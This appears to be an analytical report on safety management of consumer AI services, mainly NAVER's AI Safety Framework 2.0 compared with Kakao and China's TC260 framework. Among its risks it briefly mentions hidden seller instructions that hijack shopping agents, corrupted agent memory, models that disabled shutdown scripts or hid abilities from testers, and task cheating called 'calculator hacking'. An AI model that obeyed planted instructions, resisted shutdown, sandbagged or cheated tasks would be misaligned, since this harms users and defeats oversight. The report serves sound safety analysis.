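# Safety management of consumer AI services with tens of millions of users, from feature design to updates and operating policy

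## Why a safe model does not make a safe service

A consumer AI service is a product that the public uses directly and that relies on artificial intelligence (AI) for much of what it does, such as a chatbot, a shopping assistant or a summary above search results. Each service contains at least one model, the trained AI system that turns an input into an output. The operator (the company that runs the service) adds instructions, filters, memory, menus, accounts and rules, and can change most of these without training anything. Service-level safety means judging and managing the safety of that whole product in the setting where people use it.

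NAVER, the South Korean search and shopping company, launched a search-summary feature called AI Briefing in March 2025. By that November, more than 30 million people were using it and it covered 15% of search queries, according to *[Conference Call] Naver* (The Asia Business Daily, 2025). In July 2026, the company shifted the focus of its safety framework from the model to the service. Following a single request shows why a company might do that.

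### One request, step by step

Suppose a fifteen-year-old asks a general chatbot how to lose five kilos before the summer. The case is invented, but the steps in handling it are ordinary, though their order varies and some services skip a few.

The service starts with the user's account. If a minor gave her real birth date, the operator can apply stricter settings to everything that follows. If she lied or never logged in, the rest of the system will treat her as an adult unless the operator has chosen a cautious default for users of unknown age.

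Next, the service places a system prompt ahead of her question. These standing instructions from the operator shape every answer, though she normally never sees them. An employee can rewrite a line in minutes. A line that forbids calorie targets for minors, or one about keeping people chatting, will change what she reads.

The next part of the service is memory, a feature that keeps facts from earlier conversations. She may have mentioned last week that she had stopped eating lunch. The operator decides whether the service stores that, for how long, and whether it reaches the model today. The service may also search the web and give the model a few pages to draw on, and a hospital leaflet will lead to a different answer from a crash-diet blog. *To Implement AI Responsibly, Third-Party Deployments Must Require Safeguards* (2024), a report from the Center for American Progress, a US think tank,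 lists limiting these sources among the safety tools for AI applications, along with replacing free typing with a fixed menu.

All of this happens before the model runs. *Context Scaling* (Qiu, 2026) writes a model as P_θ(d | c), the probability of an output d given a context c, where θ stands for the trained parameters. The system prompt, the memory and the retrieved pages are all part of c, so an operator can change the answer a great deal while θ stays exactly as it was when the developer tested it. The paper also sorts the ways in which context fails. The service may have no access to the fact about the lunches; a summary may have reduced it to "interested in dieting"; the service may store it but not pass it to the model; or the model may receive it but not use it. Only the last is mainly a failure of the model. *Context Scaling* is a position paper without a new experiment, so it does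 not measure how common each failure is.

The operator also picks the model. A multi-model service sends different requests, or parts of one request, to different models, and a rule that saves money may send a short question like hers to a small model that handles eating disorders badly. The operator can install a new version under the same product name, as OpenAI did with the 2025 GPT-4o update that it soon withdrew. It can also raise the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each word. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) tested several models by repeating the same safety prompts at different temperatures. Models that scored alike on a quick test, with three answers per prompt at temperature zero, could have quite different failure rates under repeated sampling.

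Before a teenager sees the model's draft answer, a filter may check it. A filter, also called a guardrail, is a separate classifier that blocks or flags some inputs or outputs, and the operator sets the score at which it acts. Lowering that score stops more of the dangerous diet plans, but also more of the harmless recipes. The operator also designs the screen, which can show a helpline link under the answer or a button that offers to turn the answer into a 30-day plan. Finally, the service writes the exchange to a log. Unless the operator keeps and reviews that log, it may never learn that a thousand other teenagers got the same reply.

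Outsiders can hardly measure how much the service around a model affects its behaviour, but OpenAI has published some figures. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried to forecast how often a new model would misbehave in ChatGPT. They took real conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, had the new model write the next answer, and used another model to grade it. Their data covered about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments. Across their categories of misbehaviour, the rate often changed more while one model was in use than when a new model replaced it. They warn that changes to the system prompt and other parts of the deployment confound this comparison, so it doesn't isolate the service's contribution, but it does show that behaviour changed while the model stayed the same.

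Their worst forecast supports the same conclusion. For GPT-5.4, they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 of "calculator hacking", a form of cheating on tasks, but found 35.2 in live use. They put most of the gap down to mismatches between the simulated and live environments, which both used the same model. Such mismatches can arise when a simulation reproduces a model's tools poorly.

### One model in two products

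NAVER runs a shopping agent alongside AI Briefing. The Asia Business Daily's *What Humidifier Should We Buy for Our Home?* describes a trial in which the agent was asked for a humidifier suitable for a home with a baby. It ran five searches, went through about 50 documents and produced a buying guide with recommended products.

A model that runs both products could misread a review and conclude that a certain humidifier switches itself off when the tank runs dry. In a search summary, the mistake would be a false sentence near links that a careful reader can open. In the shopping agent, it would move the humidifier up the list, and the buyer would see the recommendation without the misread review behind it. If the agent could also pay, the mistake would lead to a purchase. NAVER is heading in that direction. The Korea Times (2025) reported its plan to move from AI that collects and summarises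 information to agents that act for users, and *AI탭 꺼낸 네이버, '실행형 AI 검색' 본격화* (주, 2026) describes a future agent that would take a user from a question about a picture through to booking and buying.

Other risks grow when a model can act for the user. A seller who hides instructions in a product page, hoping the model will follow them, gains little from a distorted summary but more from an agent that can buy things with a customer's card. The agent also uses personal data, as The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Launches AI Agent That Helps With Personalized Shopping* noted, so a leak would expose more. A shop also has a commercial reason to steer people towards some products, which tests of the model alone would not detect.

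A search summary can do more harm than the agent. Tens of millions of people read these summaries, some of them about medicines, and a wrong dose could do far more damage than buying the wrong humidifier. The operator needs different checks for each. The summary needs checks on accuracy and sourcing, and the agent needs those plus spending limits, confirmation before payment and resistance to planted instructions.

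### The arithmetic of scale

A failure that is rare per message can still happen often in a large service. Suppose a service has 40 million weekly users who each send 20 messages, for a total of 800 million messages a week. If it fails badly once in a million messages, it fails 800 times a week, or more than 40,000 times a year. The service still looks excellent to almost every user, because at most one in 50,000 encounters the failure in a given week.

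The expected number of failures is the number of messages multiplied by the probability of failure per message. Broadwater's testing method uses the same idea and treats every answer as an independent trial, but Broadwater cautions that answers from a live service may be correlated. Correlation does not change the average of 800, but it can cause failures to cluster. For example, a bad line in a system prompt can cause tens of thousands of failures in one afternoon of an otherwise quiet month.

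Tests before launch are poor at finding failures this rare. A thousand test messages have about one chance in a thousand of turning up a one-in-a-million failure. By a standard rule of thumb, a test of n representative cases with no failures rules out, at 95% confidence, only rates above roughly 3/n. For a thousand messages that is 0.3%, which would still allow up to 2.4 million failures a week in the illustrative service. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, put typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day. Even with OpenAI's data, Williams and colleagues set their threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour at about 0.003% of traffic, which would be 24,000 messages a week in the illustrative service.

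Instead of counting failures, Jones and colleagues estimate the probability that each test query will produce the harmful behaviour, even when a single try usually would not. The highest of these probabilities rise in a regular way as the number of queries grows, so a small test can help estimate the risk in a large deployment. When they used 900 queries to forecast misuse risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure.

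The method assumes that test queries resemble live ones, and I expect it to fail on this point in a consumer service. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) notes that forecasts can go wrong when live use contains a rare kind of input that the test set lacks. New features introduce such inputs. When a service starts to accept photographs or opens to teenagers, its inputs change immediately.

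The acceptable number of failures depends on how much harm each one does. With the same model, 800 failures a week could be wrong opening times, which are a nuisance, or replies that encourage a suicidal person, which are a disaster.

### From the model to the service

Companies first wrote safety commitments for their models. In September 2023 AI developers began to publish frontier safety policies, which set out how they will test their most advanced models for the potential to cause severe harm and what they will do if they find it. METR, the research organisation that introduced the idea, counted twelve companies with such a policy in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of them set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company must add safeguards, such as being able to help someone build a biological weapon or attack computer networks.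 Most also name conditions for stopping deployment or development. These policies are meant to catch a dangerous model early, whatever product it might end up in.

NAVER was one of the twelve. Its *AI Safety Framework (ASF)* (2024) dealt with two dangers, loss of human control over AI and deliberate misuse. It called for assessing the most capable systems every three months, or sooner if performance grew sixfold. METR does not list the framework among the policies with capability thresholds, but the framework's review schedule still depended on how capable the AI system was.

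Under its *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026), NAVER now classifies and assesses risk service by service, and it gives three reasons. First, it has built AI into many products under its On-Service AI strategy, including AI Briefing, the shopping agent and the conversational search service AI Tab, and it holds that the types of risk and the safety required can differ between services "even for the same AI model". Second, more services now combine several models, large and small, in-house and external, so a review has to cover how they work together. Third, South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services* (Lee, 2026) reports that Song Dae-seop, who leads AI safety policy at NAVER, described the new problem as how to design and run services for tens of millions of people using various models. *AI 안전성도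 '셀프 점검'에서 외부 검증으로···네카오 대응은* (유, 2026) reports that Kakao, another large Korean internet company, is widening its safety management in the same direction.

NAVER's arguments about having many products and using a mix of models would apply to any company in its position. The new law helps explain the timing but does not show where harm comes from. NAVER supports none of these three arguments with incident data, so OpenAI's measurements are better evidence for NAVER's claim than anything in NAVER's own framework.

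People who worry mainly about catastrophe have reason to think this shift of attention is misplaced. A model that can help a novice make a biological weapon is dangerous in every service that uses it. It is also dangerous outside those services, because anyone who steals its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) can run it without age checks, filters or logs. OpenAI's policy, as METR quotes it, requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches a "Critical" capability, "irrespective of deployment plans". California's Senate Bill 53 similarly requires large developers to describe their thresholds for catastrophic capabilities, and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act defines tiers of risk by what a model can do. NAVER's new framework gives this worry some support, since it builds on the misuse risks of 2024 and does not mention loss of control.

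This seems right as an account of the gravest dangers, and no service team can make up for a stolen model. But it doesn't protect the girl with the diet question. No capability threshold will block a model for being able to write a meal plan, and most of what can go wrong for her depends on settings that the operator controls.

The two levels also depend on each other. All twelve policies METR counted rely partly on safeguards at deployment, such as limits on who may use a model, and some of those safeguards work only if the service's operator keeps them on. In 2024 the Center for American Progress found that companies building on another developer's model were mostly free to leave its safety tools off. Operators also cannot tell whether their service needs a filter for biological weapons until someone has tested what the model can do.

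## What a service-level framework contains

The practical content of NAVER's AI Safety Framework 2.0 takes up less than half of its thirteen pages. It consists of a grid for sorting possible harms, a matrix for grading services, and short passages on safety testing and on what the company tells users. A company-wide review process called CHEC 2.0 connects these parts to each product team's work.

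Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks for catastrophic risks from advanced AI and asked what each one commits its company to do. The same question is a good test of a framework for services. A company can break a specific promise, such as to test a service every three months or to hold back a launch if a test goes badly, but it can hardly break a promise to take suitable measures.

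### Nine kinds of harm

Each cell in the grid, which NAVER calls the AI Risk Taxonomy, pairs one of three groups the company wants to protect with one of three values. The groups are users, members of society and the "AI service ecosystem". The values are protecting life and physical safety, protecting economic value, and preventing unjust discrimination. NAVER gives no examples for the cells, so the ones below are invented.

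| | Users | Members of society | AI service ecosystem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life and physical safety | A chatbot gives a teenager a starvation diet | Someone reads a wrong dose in a search summary and gives it to a relative | Hard to fill |
| Economic value | A shopping agent obeys a fraudulent seller | A summary invents a hygiene scandal at a restaurant | Publishers lose readers who stop at the summary |
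| Unjust discrimination | A loan feature gives women lower estimates | An image tool draws every cleaner as a foreigner | Hard to fill |

Two cells of the grid are hard to fill because of NAVER's definitions. The company promises to protect the life and physical safety of "users and the public" and to prevent discrimination against "any person". Only its definition of economic value mentions the ecosystem, a term it never explains. If the ecosystem means the publishers, sellers and developers around a service, they can lose money, but a seller whose life is in danger already counts as a member of society, so in practice the grid has seven usable cells.

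Its main strength is the middle column. The restaurant owner in the example never opened the product, so she never saw the bad answer and can't report it. Having to fill in the column should keep a team from overlooking her, which testers tend to do when they grade each answer by its effect on the person who asked.

The list of values is weaker because it has no clear place for some harms. A man who talks to a chatbot for six hours a day and stops seeing his friends has suffered no physical harm, at least not yet. The framework doesn't mention privacy, so a team would have to count a leaked chat history as an economic loss or leave it out. A false story that sways an election has no obvious place either. NAVER knew about some of these harms in 2024, when it invited people to attack language models in a public challenge whose seven categories included disinformation and human rights violations.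 The company may deal with such matters under other policies, and it says that teams also collect risks that come up while they plan, build and run a service. Still, people who work from a checklist tend to overlook risks that aren't on it.

### The matrix

Once a team has listed the possible harms, it grades the service with the AI Impact Assessment Matrix. The team first decides which domain the service belongs to. NAVER puts a service in the "special domain" if it falls in an area of high-impact AI under South Korea's AI Basic Act, such as medical devices or loan screening. All other services are in the general domain, where the team also decides whether the scope of use is broad or narrow. Finally, the team rates the impact on the people and values in the grid as high or low.

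| Service | Label | What the company promises |
|---|---|---|
| Special domain, high impact | High risk | An impact assessment before launch, and safety evaluations that continue afterwards |
| Special domain, low impact | Notable risk | Safety measures in advance, suited to the service and the domain |
| General domain, broad scope | Notable risk | Safety measures in advance, with an eye to use for many purposes |
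| General domain, narrow scope, low impact | Low risk | Basic safety measures, then response and improvement after launch |

These choices allow six combinations, but NAVER lists only four measures. Its commentary covers one of the missing cases by giving the middle treatment to any general service with a high expected impact, which would include one with a narrow scope. The treatment of a broad service with a low impact is still unclear, because the matrix attaches the middle label to broad scope while the commentary mentions only high-impact services at that level. A company with many popular and mostly harmless features will often face this case.

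### Three invented services

A seller on a shopping site might use a tool that turns a photo and a few keywords into a one-paragraph product description. Product descriptions are not on the law's list of sensitive areas, so the domain is general, and the tool does a single job, so the scope is narrow. The team goes through the grid and finds little risk, since a clumsy description would at worst lose the seller a sale. The tool therefore gets the lowest label, and the team can launch with basic measures and fix problems as they arise.

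Then somebody points out that the tool could leave peanuts out of the description of a snack. This could kill a buyer, and because the buyer has never used the tool, the risk belongs under the life and physical safety of members of society. Whether the impact is now high depends on what NAVER means by the "expected" impact of a service, which could be the worst harm that the team can foresee or something closer to an average over all descriptions. A team that goes by the worst case will move the tool up a level and prepare a safeguard before launch, perhaps by copying allergens word for word from the seller's ingredient list, while a team that goes by the average will leave the grade unchanged. The 2024 version of the framework included an instruction for staff to calculate the probability of risks, but the new one does not mention probability.

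The tool's scope is also less certain than it looked. In the matrix, NAVER explains a broad scope as use across diverse purposes, and the tool has one purpose. But NAVER also says that a service's impact may change as its scope expands, which sounds more like growth in the number of users. If half a million sellers adopt the tool, millions of buyers will read what it writes. Which meaning applies matters for NAVER because almost everything it launches reaches a lot of people.

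The chatbot that the fifteen-year-old asked about dieting is harder to place. Its operator built it for general use, which suggests the general domain. But people also ask it about medicines and debts, and NAVER does not say whether a service's domain depends on its intended purpose or its actual use. If actual use counts, only some of the conversations belong in the special domain, and the matrix has no place for a service that falls in both domains.

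Suppose the team settles on the general domain. The scope is broad on any reading, and the diet question shows that the impact on some users is high, so the chatbot gets the middle label. That is the highest label a general service can get, because NAVER reserves the top one for the special domain. A general chatbot that might encourage a suicidal user or explain how to make a poison therefore gets the same label as a low-impact feature in a medical product. This looks like a design mistake. The sector can be a useful first clue to how much harm a service could do, but here it also limits how high the grade can go.

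The last example is a payment app feature that uses a user's spending to estimate whether a partner bank would lend to her, and how much. Loan screening is on the law's list, but this feature only predicts the bank's decision. A cautious team would still put it in the special domain, while a team in a hurry would call it general and narrow because the bank does its own screening. Assessing the impact requires a similar judgement. If the estimates run low for women, some of them will never apply, and the team could record both an economic loss and unjust discrimination. It could also decide that there is no loss until the bank rejects an application.

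A team that is cautious on both points will give the feature the top label, a team that is cautious on only one will give it the middle label, and a team that is cautious on neither will give it the lowest. The same feature can therefore end up at any of the three levels without anyone misreading the text. NAVER may have internal guidance that narrows the choice, and a short public document can't include every scoring rule. Still, two or three worked examples would have helped and would have taken the company little effort.

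### Testing, notices and the feedback loop

A service's grade determines how much preparation it gets. In the safety evaluation, NAVER checks whether the service works as intended and whether it produces harmful or inaccurate outputs, then decides whether it meets "our safety standards". NAVER does not publish those standards, name any test or explain what happens to a service that fails. In 2024, by contrast, it named three Korean-language datasets, SQuARe, KoSBi and KoBBQ, that it applied to its HyperCLOVA X models. Such datasets test a model's answers and would reveal little about a payment step or an allergen list, which may be why the new framework leaves them out.

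The passage on evaluation also makes the matrix less clear. In it, NAVER promises to keep evaluating services after launch, whatever their grade, and elsewhere it mentions impact assessments before and after launch in equally general terms. In the matrix, these two measures distinguish the top level from the others. If the general promises apply to every service, the top level adds nothing on paper, and if they apply only to the top level, they are worded too broadly. The first reading would be much better for users of the chatbot, who could then expect it to get an impact assessment even though it is graded at the middle level.

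NAVER promises to explain to users how it uses AI in a service, in accessible terms and at different levels of detail. It also promises an easily recognisable notice when generative AI produces something that is both hard to tell from real content and capable of misleading or harming people. For example, a photorealistic picture of a nonexistent flat in a rental listing would need a notice, but an obvious cartoon would not.

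Such notices do more to address deception than error. A user who knows that a machine wrote a summary still doesn't know whether summaries about medicines are wrong once in a hundred times or once in a million. NAVER offers channels for feedback and problem reports, but it does not promise to publish error rates or to tell users when it discovers that an earlier answer they received was dangerous.

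NAVER uses these reports in a cycle meant to keep the framework up to date. Suppose staff reading them notice that some people talk to the chatbot through most of the night. The product team would take this to the AI Safety Center, which guides such teams. NAVER would then add the new risk to its taxonomy, use the taxonomy in the next assessment, and develop new safety measures from the results. Nothing in the framework prevents the company from extending "physical safety" to cover lost sleep or adding a fourth value for mental health.

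NAVER sets no deadline for the loop and does not say whether it regrades existing services when it adds a risk to the taxonomy. Without regrading, the addition will help the next chatbot more than the current one, although the promised ongoing evaluation might cover the gap. The company says it regularly shares its safety work in publications such as a progress report. If that report listed each risk added to the taxonomy, with the date and the services that changed as a result, outsiders could see whether the loop works.

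### What became of "Do not deploy"

NAVER published the first version of the framework, now known as the Beta, on 17 June 2024. It had separate tools for loss of control and for misuse.

NAVER defined loss of control as AI systems causing "severe disempowerment of the human species". For this risk, it classified systems on a scale of capability and suggested the amount of computing as an indicator. The quarterly reviews applied only to frontier systems, the most capable ones available now or soon, and a sixfold rise in performance could bring a review forward. Less advanced "hyperscale" systems had no evaluation cycle, and NAVER planned to set one for future systems once their abilities became clearer.

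For misuse, NAVER used a matrix that classified systems by purpose (general or special) and need for safety guardrails (low or high). It would deploy a general-purpose system with a low need and monitor it afterwards. If the need was high, it would withhold the system until it had taken further measures. It would open a special-purpose system with a low need only to authorised users. For a special-purpose system with a high need, the instruction was "Do not deploy AI systems".

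No cell in the 2026 matrix rules out a launch outright. Where the Beta had a refusal, NAVER now promises an assessment before launch and evaluations after it, which assumes a launch. The promise to withhold a system has become a promise to prepare safety measures in advance. That still implies some delay, but the firm wording and the restriction to authorised users are gone. NAVER can still refuse to launch a service, since it judges each one against its internal standards and its board has the final say, but the public can't tell what would lead to a refusal.

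Part of this has an innocent explanation, because the meaning of "special" has changed. In the Beta, NAVER's example of a special use was making biochemical weapons, while in Framework 2.0 the word refers to sensitive areas listed in a law. Many high-impact services in medicine or lending are worth having, so it would make no sense to carry the old cell over to the new matrix and bar them all from launch.

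The danger that the Beta addressed still exists, and the new matrix handles it badly. If a general chatbot could help someone make a biological weapon, its domain would count as general, so its label could go no higher than the middle level. Under the Beta, NAVER would at least have withheld the chatbot until it had added safeguards.

Framework 2.0 leaves out the loss-of-control category, and NAVER gives no reason. The closest it comes to one is on the last page, where it notes that agents reason and act within limits set by their users and promises to examine risks that it may need to define. Small failures of control still fit the new grid. For example, an agent that spends money without permission harms a user's economic value. But the framework has no cell, test or review date for the large-scale danger that NAVER said in 2024 it took "seriously".

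The old rules may still apply. The Beta's title page now lists the AI Safety Center as the document's manager. NAVER created that centre in March 2026, so it seems to have edited the Beta since then and left the refusal cell in. Framework 2.0 also doesn't withdraw the earlier text. Perhaps NAVER still assesses its frontier models every quarter under the Beta and uses the new framework for everything built on them. That would be a sensible division, but NAVER would need to confirm it.

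If the new text has replaced the old one, NAVER has gained far more coverage of everyday harm than it has lost. The loan feature could unfairly deny women credit without any misuse or loss of human control, so the Beta had no category that really fit the problem. The Beta's review schedule also didn't account for changes to the service around a model, and a less advanced model could serve millions of people with no evaluation cycle.

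The losses are fewer, but they were the parts that an outsider could check, for example by asking whether a quarterly review took place. The refusal cell established that NAVER could refuse a launch request. It was less of a constraint than it looks, because NAVER described the case as one that might arise "in theory", and a company gives up little by promising not to sell a weapons assistant.

### Kakao and China

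Kakao announced its AI Safety Initiative in October 2024, four months after the Beta. According to the Asia Business Daily's *Kakao Establishes AI Risk Management System Kakao ASI... Proactive Risk Identification*, the initiative covers AI systems from design, testing and deployment to monitoring and updates. It consists of ethical principles, a three-level governance structure, and a repeating cycle in which staff identify, assess and respond to risks.

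Kakao's *AI ethical principles and AI risk management framework* lists ten principles, including privacy, and these are the most useful part to compare with NAVER's grid. Under "user subjectivity", the company says it tries to prevent both excessive dependence on AI and uses of it that threaten people's physical, mental or social safety. This clearly covers the man who talks to a chatbot for six hours a day. Kakao also says it tells users about risk factors, as long as doing so does not hurt its competitiveness. This goes further than a notice that a service uses AI.

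A team cannot tell from principles alone how much work to do, and Kakao publishes less guidance on this than NAVER. Kakao divides development into four stages, from planning to operation, and has staff check seven items, such as bias and transparency. It does not publish a matrix or state what a bad result on the checklist means for a launch. A Kakao team with the loan feature would know which issues to consider, but it could not work out even a disputed grade from what Kakao has published.

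China's framework is a much larger document, addressed to the whole industry. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, released it on 14 September 2026 after drawing on research institutes and companies under the guidance of the country's internet regulator. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the law scholar Wen Yuheng describes it as a non-mandatory benchmark that regulators may follow when they oversee AI products.

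TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) has separate guidelines for developing models, building and deploying applications, operating them and using them. It also distinguishes the responsibilities of model developers, service providers and users. This division suits consumer services well because the company that runs a chatbot has its own duties, whoever trained the model, and they continue after launch. CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report carried by the state broadcaster, explains that companies should build safety requirements into every step from design and launch to operation and withdrawal. NAVER does not discuss withdrawal, though closing a service that people rely on can harm them. The CNR report also describes a system of checks that combines company self-assessment, third-party verification and spot checks by regulators.

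The three frameworks classify the same event differently. Suppose a seller hides an instruction on a product page and a shopping agent follows it. NAVER would file this under users and economic value, since its definition covers harm from "external factors". Kakao separates technical risks, which come from the AI, from ethical risks, which come from people. A person planted the instruction and the AI followed it, so the case could fit either category. TC260 sorts risks by whether they arise in the technology, its application or society at large. It lists malicious instructions among the risks of models, and hijacked goals and contaminated tool responses among the risks of agents.

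NAVER's scheme shows clearly who needs protection, while TC260's leads more directly to what an engineer has to fix. An operator would benefit from using both. TC260 is especially specific about memory, warning that an agent may store the wrong information or distort what it stores, and that attackers may corrupt or steal it. A team about to add memory to a chatbot could quickly turn that list into tests, but would get much less help from NAVER's cell labelled "users, economic value".

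TC260 names three factors for grading applications: the setting in which people use them, their level of intelligence and the scale of their use. Setting and scale correspond roughly to NAVER's domain and scope, but NAVER's matrix has no counterpart for intelligence. A search summary and an agent that can make payments may share a domain and scope, in which case NAVER's teams can distinguish them only by the impact rating. Framework 2.0 nearly reverses the approach of the Beta, which based its reviews on capability and paid little attention to setting.

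The previous Chinese edition, from 2025, turned such factors into five grades of risk, from low to extremely serious, according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found the system "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic" and noted that it left regulators in each sector to adapt the grades. Ten days after releasing that edition, the committee invited organisations to help draft a formal grading standard. A vague framework is less of a problem if a precise standard follows, but NAVER has not announced one.

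The Chinese text also covers services without dropping loss of control. TC260 makes preventing loss of control one of five governing principles, and it cites reports of models that disabled a shutdown script or hid their abilities from testers. Service safety and loss of control are both relevant to NAVER, because it develops its own large models as well as running services. The comparison is still not quite fair, since a national committee has to cover everyone who builds or uses AI.

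| | NAVER, Beta (2024) | NAVER, 2.0 (2026) | Kakao (2024) | TC260, 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main subject | AI systems, above all frontier models | Services | AI systems, from design to updates | Models, applications and their operation |
| Sorts risks by | Loss of control or misuse | Who is harmed, and which value | Whether the AI or a person is the source | Where the risk arises |
| Grades risks by | Capability; purpose and need for guardrails | Domain, scope and impact | An assessment with no published criteria | Setting, intelligence and scale |
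| Review after launch | Monitoring; frontier systems every three months | Ongoing, no fixed interval | Monitoring as one of four stages | Continues through operation |
| Covers loss of control | Yes | No | Not named | Yes |
| Measurable threshold for refusing a launch | No; a refusal cell without a number | No | No | No figure in the grading principle |

The last row is the weakest for all of them. The Beta's sixfold rise is a number, but it triggered an assessment rather than blocking anything. Frameworks for models are supposed to do better. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) quotes a rule that asks developers to set "clear and measurable thresholds for acceptable systemic risk" and add safety margins. Practice falls short there too, since the institute describes the boundary in one leading developer's May 2025 policy as qualitative.

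Companies have some good reasons not to publish a numerical limit. A single limit can't cover every kind of harm, and staff may come to treat any rate just below it as acceptable. The tests may not be ready either. In CNR's report, Wang Zhiwei, an official at a technical centre of China's internet regulator, said that regular professional testing of guardrails was still lacking.

Rare failures are hard to rule out by testing. Suppose an operator promised not to launch a chatbot unless it was 95% confident that fewer than one message in 100,000 would get a dangerous reply. By the rule of thumb for tests without failures, it would have to test about 300,000 representative messages without getting a single dangerous reply. Even then, a failure rate just under the limit would allow almost 8,000 dangerous replies a week in a service that handles 800 million messages in that time.

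Some conditions for refusing a launch don't require statistics. NAVER could state that no agent may pay without the user's confirmation, or that the loan feature will not go live until someone has compared its estimates for men and women. Anyone can check whether the confirmation step exists and the comparison took place. A product team close to launch would also find these rules much harder to dispute than a request for measures "suited to the service context".

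## Reviewing and testing a feature before launch

A product team with a deadline is badly placed to apply a launch rule alone, so large operators ask people outside the team to review new features. Suppose the team behind the chatbot that answered the diet question wants to add memory, which would let the chatbot use what someone told it last week.

### From submission to record

The team starts by describing the feature to the reviewers in detail. For a chatbot's memory feature, reviewers need to know what the chatbot will store and for how long, who in the company can read it, whether memory is on by default, and whether teenagers get it. They also need the actual system prompt, because a model told to bring up old conversations whenever it can will behave differently from one told to wait until the user asks. The team should add a list of what might go wrong, since it knows the product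 best.

NAVER's reviewers question the teams building its services through a process called the Consultation on Human-centered AI's Ethical Considerations (CHEC). The company introduced it in November 2022, according to Futurium's *AI for people*, an account of NAVER's work published on a European Commission website. Staff from the AI policy team talk with a service's planners and developers from the first plans until after launch. NAVER presents this as a way to improve a service together "rather than unilaterally inspecting" it. According to NAVER (2024), company lawyer Park Woo-chul told a UN event in December 2024 that ethics principles become platitudes when reviewers don't understand the day-to-day work.

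Planners are probably more willing to mention a half-formed worry to a colleague who is helping them than to an inspector who could block the launch. Early talks also save money, because changing a default takes minutes in a sketch and weeks in a finished app. However, reviewers who helped design a feature may find it harder to oppose.

NAVER's fullest public example is CareCall, an AI service that phones older people who live alone. It can remember that someone planned to go to hospital and ask about it a week later. According to the Futurium account, NAVER seeks separate consent for health data, limits what it keeps, and marks emergencies so that the responsible staff can respond, all of which a reviewer of a memory feature would ask about. But the account goes through NAVER's ethics principles one by one and does not identify anything that changed because of a CHEC review.

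CHEC 2.0 adds safety to the ethics review. NAVER applied it to AI Tab, which launched in June 2026. Lee and 박 (2026, *이용자 보호로 개념 확장…네이버, 'AI 안전성 체계 2.0' 공개*) both report that the company checked safety at every stage from design to launch. Both articles repeat NAVER's own account.

After the questions and the tests, the reviewers tell the team what to change. For a memory feature, they might ask the team to leave it off until a user turns it on, to keep it from teenagers, or to test it again with a different system prompt. Whether the reviewers can require these changes depends on the company. According to an October 2026 article by 박, Kakao's AI safety team judges the risks and sends its opinion to the service team, which improves the product. Once the risk is acceptable, the safety team reports to the company's risk management body, which has to approve the release.

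That approval gives the safety team's opinion some force. But Kim Kyung-hoon, who leads AI safety at Kakao, acknowledged that putting every service through these steps is hard, so the company also issues guidelines and a checklist. Meta has dealt with the same problem by automating many of its risk reviews. The article gives no rule for deciding which Kakao services get the full review, and if a team wrongly judges its own feature harmless, the feature may never be reviewed.

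The last step is to record what the reviewers examined, which risks remained, who accepted those risks and the conditions of approval. If reviewers approved a chatbot's memory feature because it deletes everything after 30 days, a colleague who later extends that period to a year needs to know that the approval no longer holds.

NAVER has not published such a record for AI Tab or disclosed what the review found. Its framework and the web page summarising it do not set out the reviewers' powers either. Outsiders cannot tell how much the review changed, if anything. There are good reasons to keep successful attacks private, but NAVER could say how many problems the reviewers found and describe one that it fixed.

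### How features add risk

A chatbot with memory may repeat something sensitive in a later, unrelated conversation. If a woman tells it about her depression on Monday, it may mention this on Friday when she asks for restaurant tips with a colleague looking at her screen. On a shared tablet, it may reveal one person's illness to another. The usual protections are to leave memory off by default, show users what the service has stored and let them delete it. A team can also bar sensitive topics from memory, but then the chatbot will forget that a fifteen-year-old asking about diets had stopped eating lunch, which is the best reason to answer her carefully. Reviewers have to decide whether it is worse to expose such information or to forget it, and the answer may differ between a diet question and a shopping list.

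A persona gives a model a name and a character. A lonely user may believe "I missed you" from a character that has used his first name for months, though the sentence would seem odd in a search tool. He may also confide in it more and check what it says less often. According to Futurium, CareCall's designers chose a friendly voice but gave the agent no gender or age. They also had it explain that it was an AI when necessary, but not on every call. An operator can go further by banning personas that pose as doctors or real people, and by keeping romantic ones away from teenagers, for whom many services have separate settings.

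When users can share answers publicly, a tasteless joke that would bother at most one person in a private chat can humiliate someone who never used the service. The danger is greatest when the feature works with pictures of real people, as Grok's image editing does. Designers can limit the audience by making private links the default, letting links expire and showing users exactly what a stranger will see.

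When an AI agent can buy or book things, its mistakes can lead to unwanted purchases or bookings. A confirmation step helps if it comes just before the payment and names the seller, the item and the full price. If the agent asks for approval at every click, people will stop reading and approve everything, so designers should have it ask only before steps that are costly or hard to undo. Spending limits protect users who approve too quickly. Kim argues in the article by 박 that checking a chatbot's answers is not enough for an agent, and that the operator needs to detect at each step whether the agent has gone beyond what the user delegated. Kakao was still preparing such checks in October 2026.

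Some risks come from how long people use a service. OpenAI added reminders to take a break to ChatGPT in August 2025. They take little work to add and leave the choice with the user, but someone who talks to a chatbot for six hours a day can easily dismiss them. A team could test whether reminders shorten very long sessions. It could also look at what prolongs them, such as a chatbot that ends every answer with a question.

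### What Snap's risk assessment lacked

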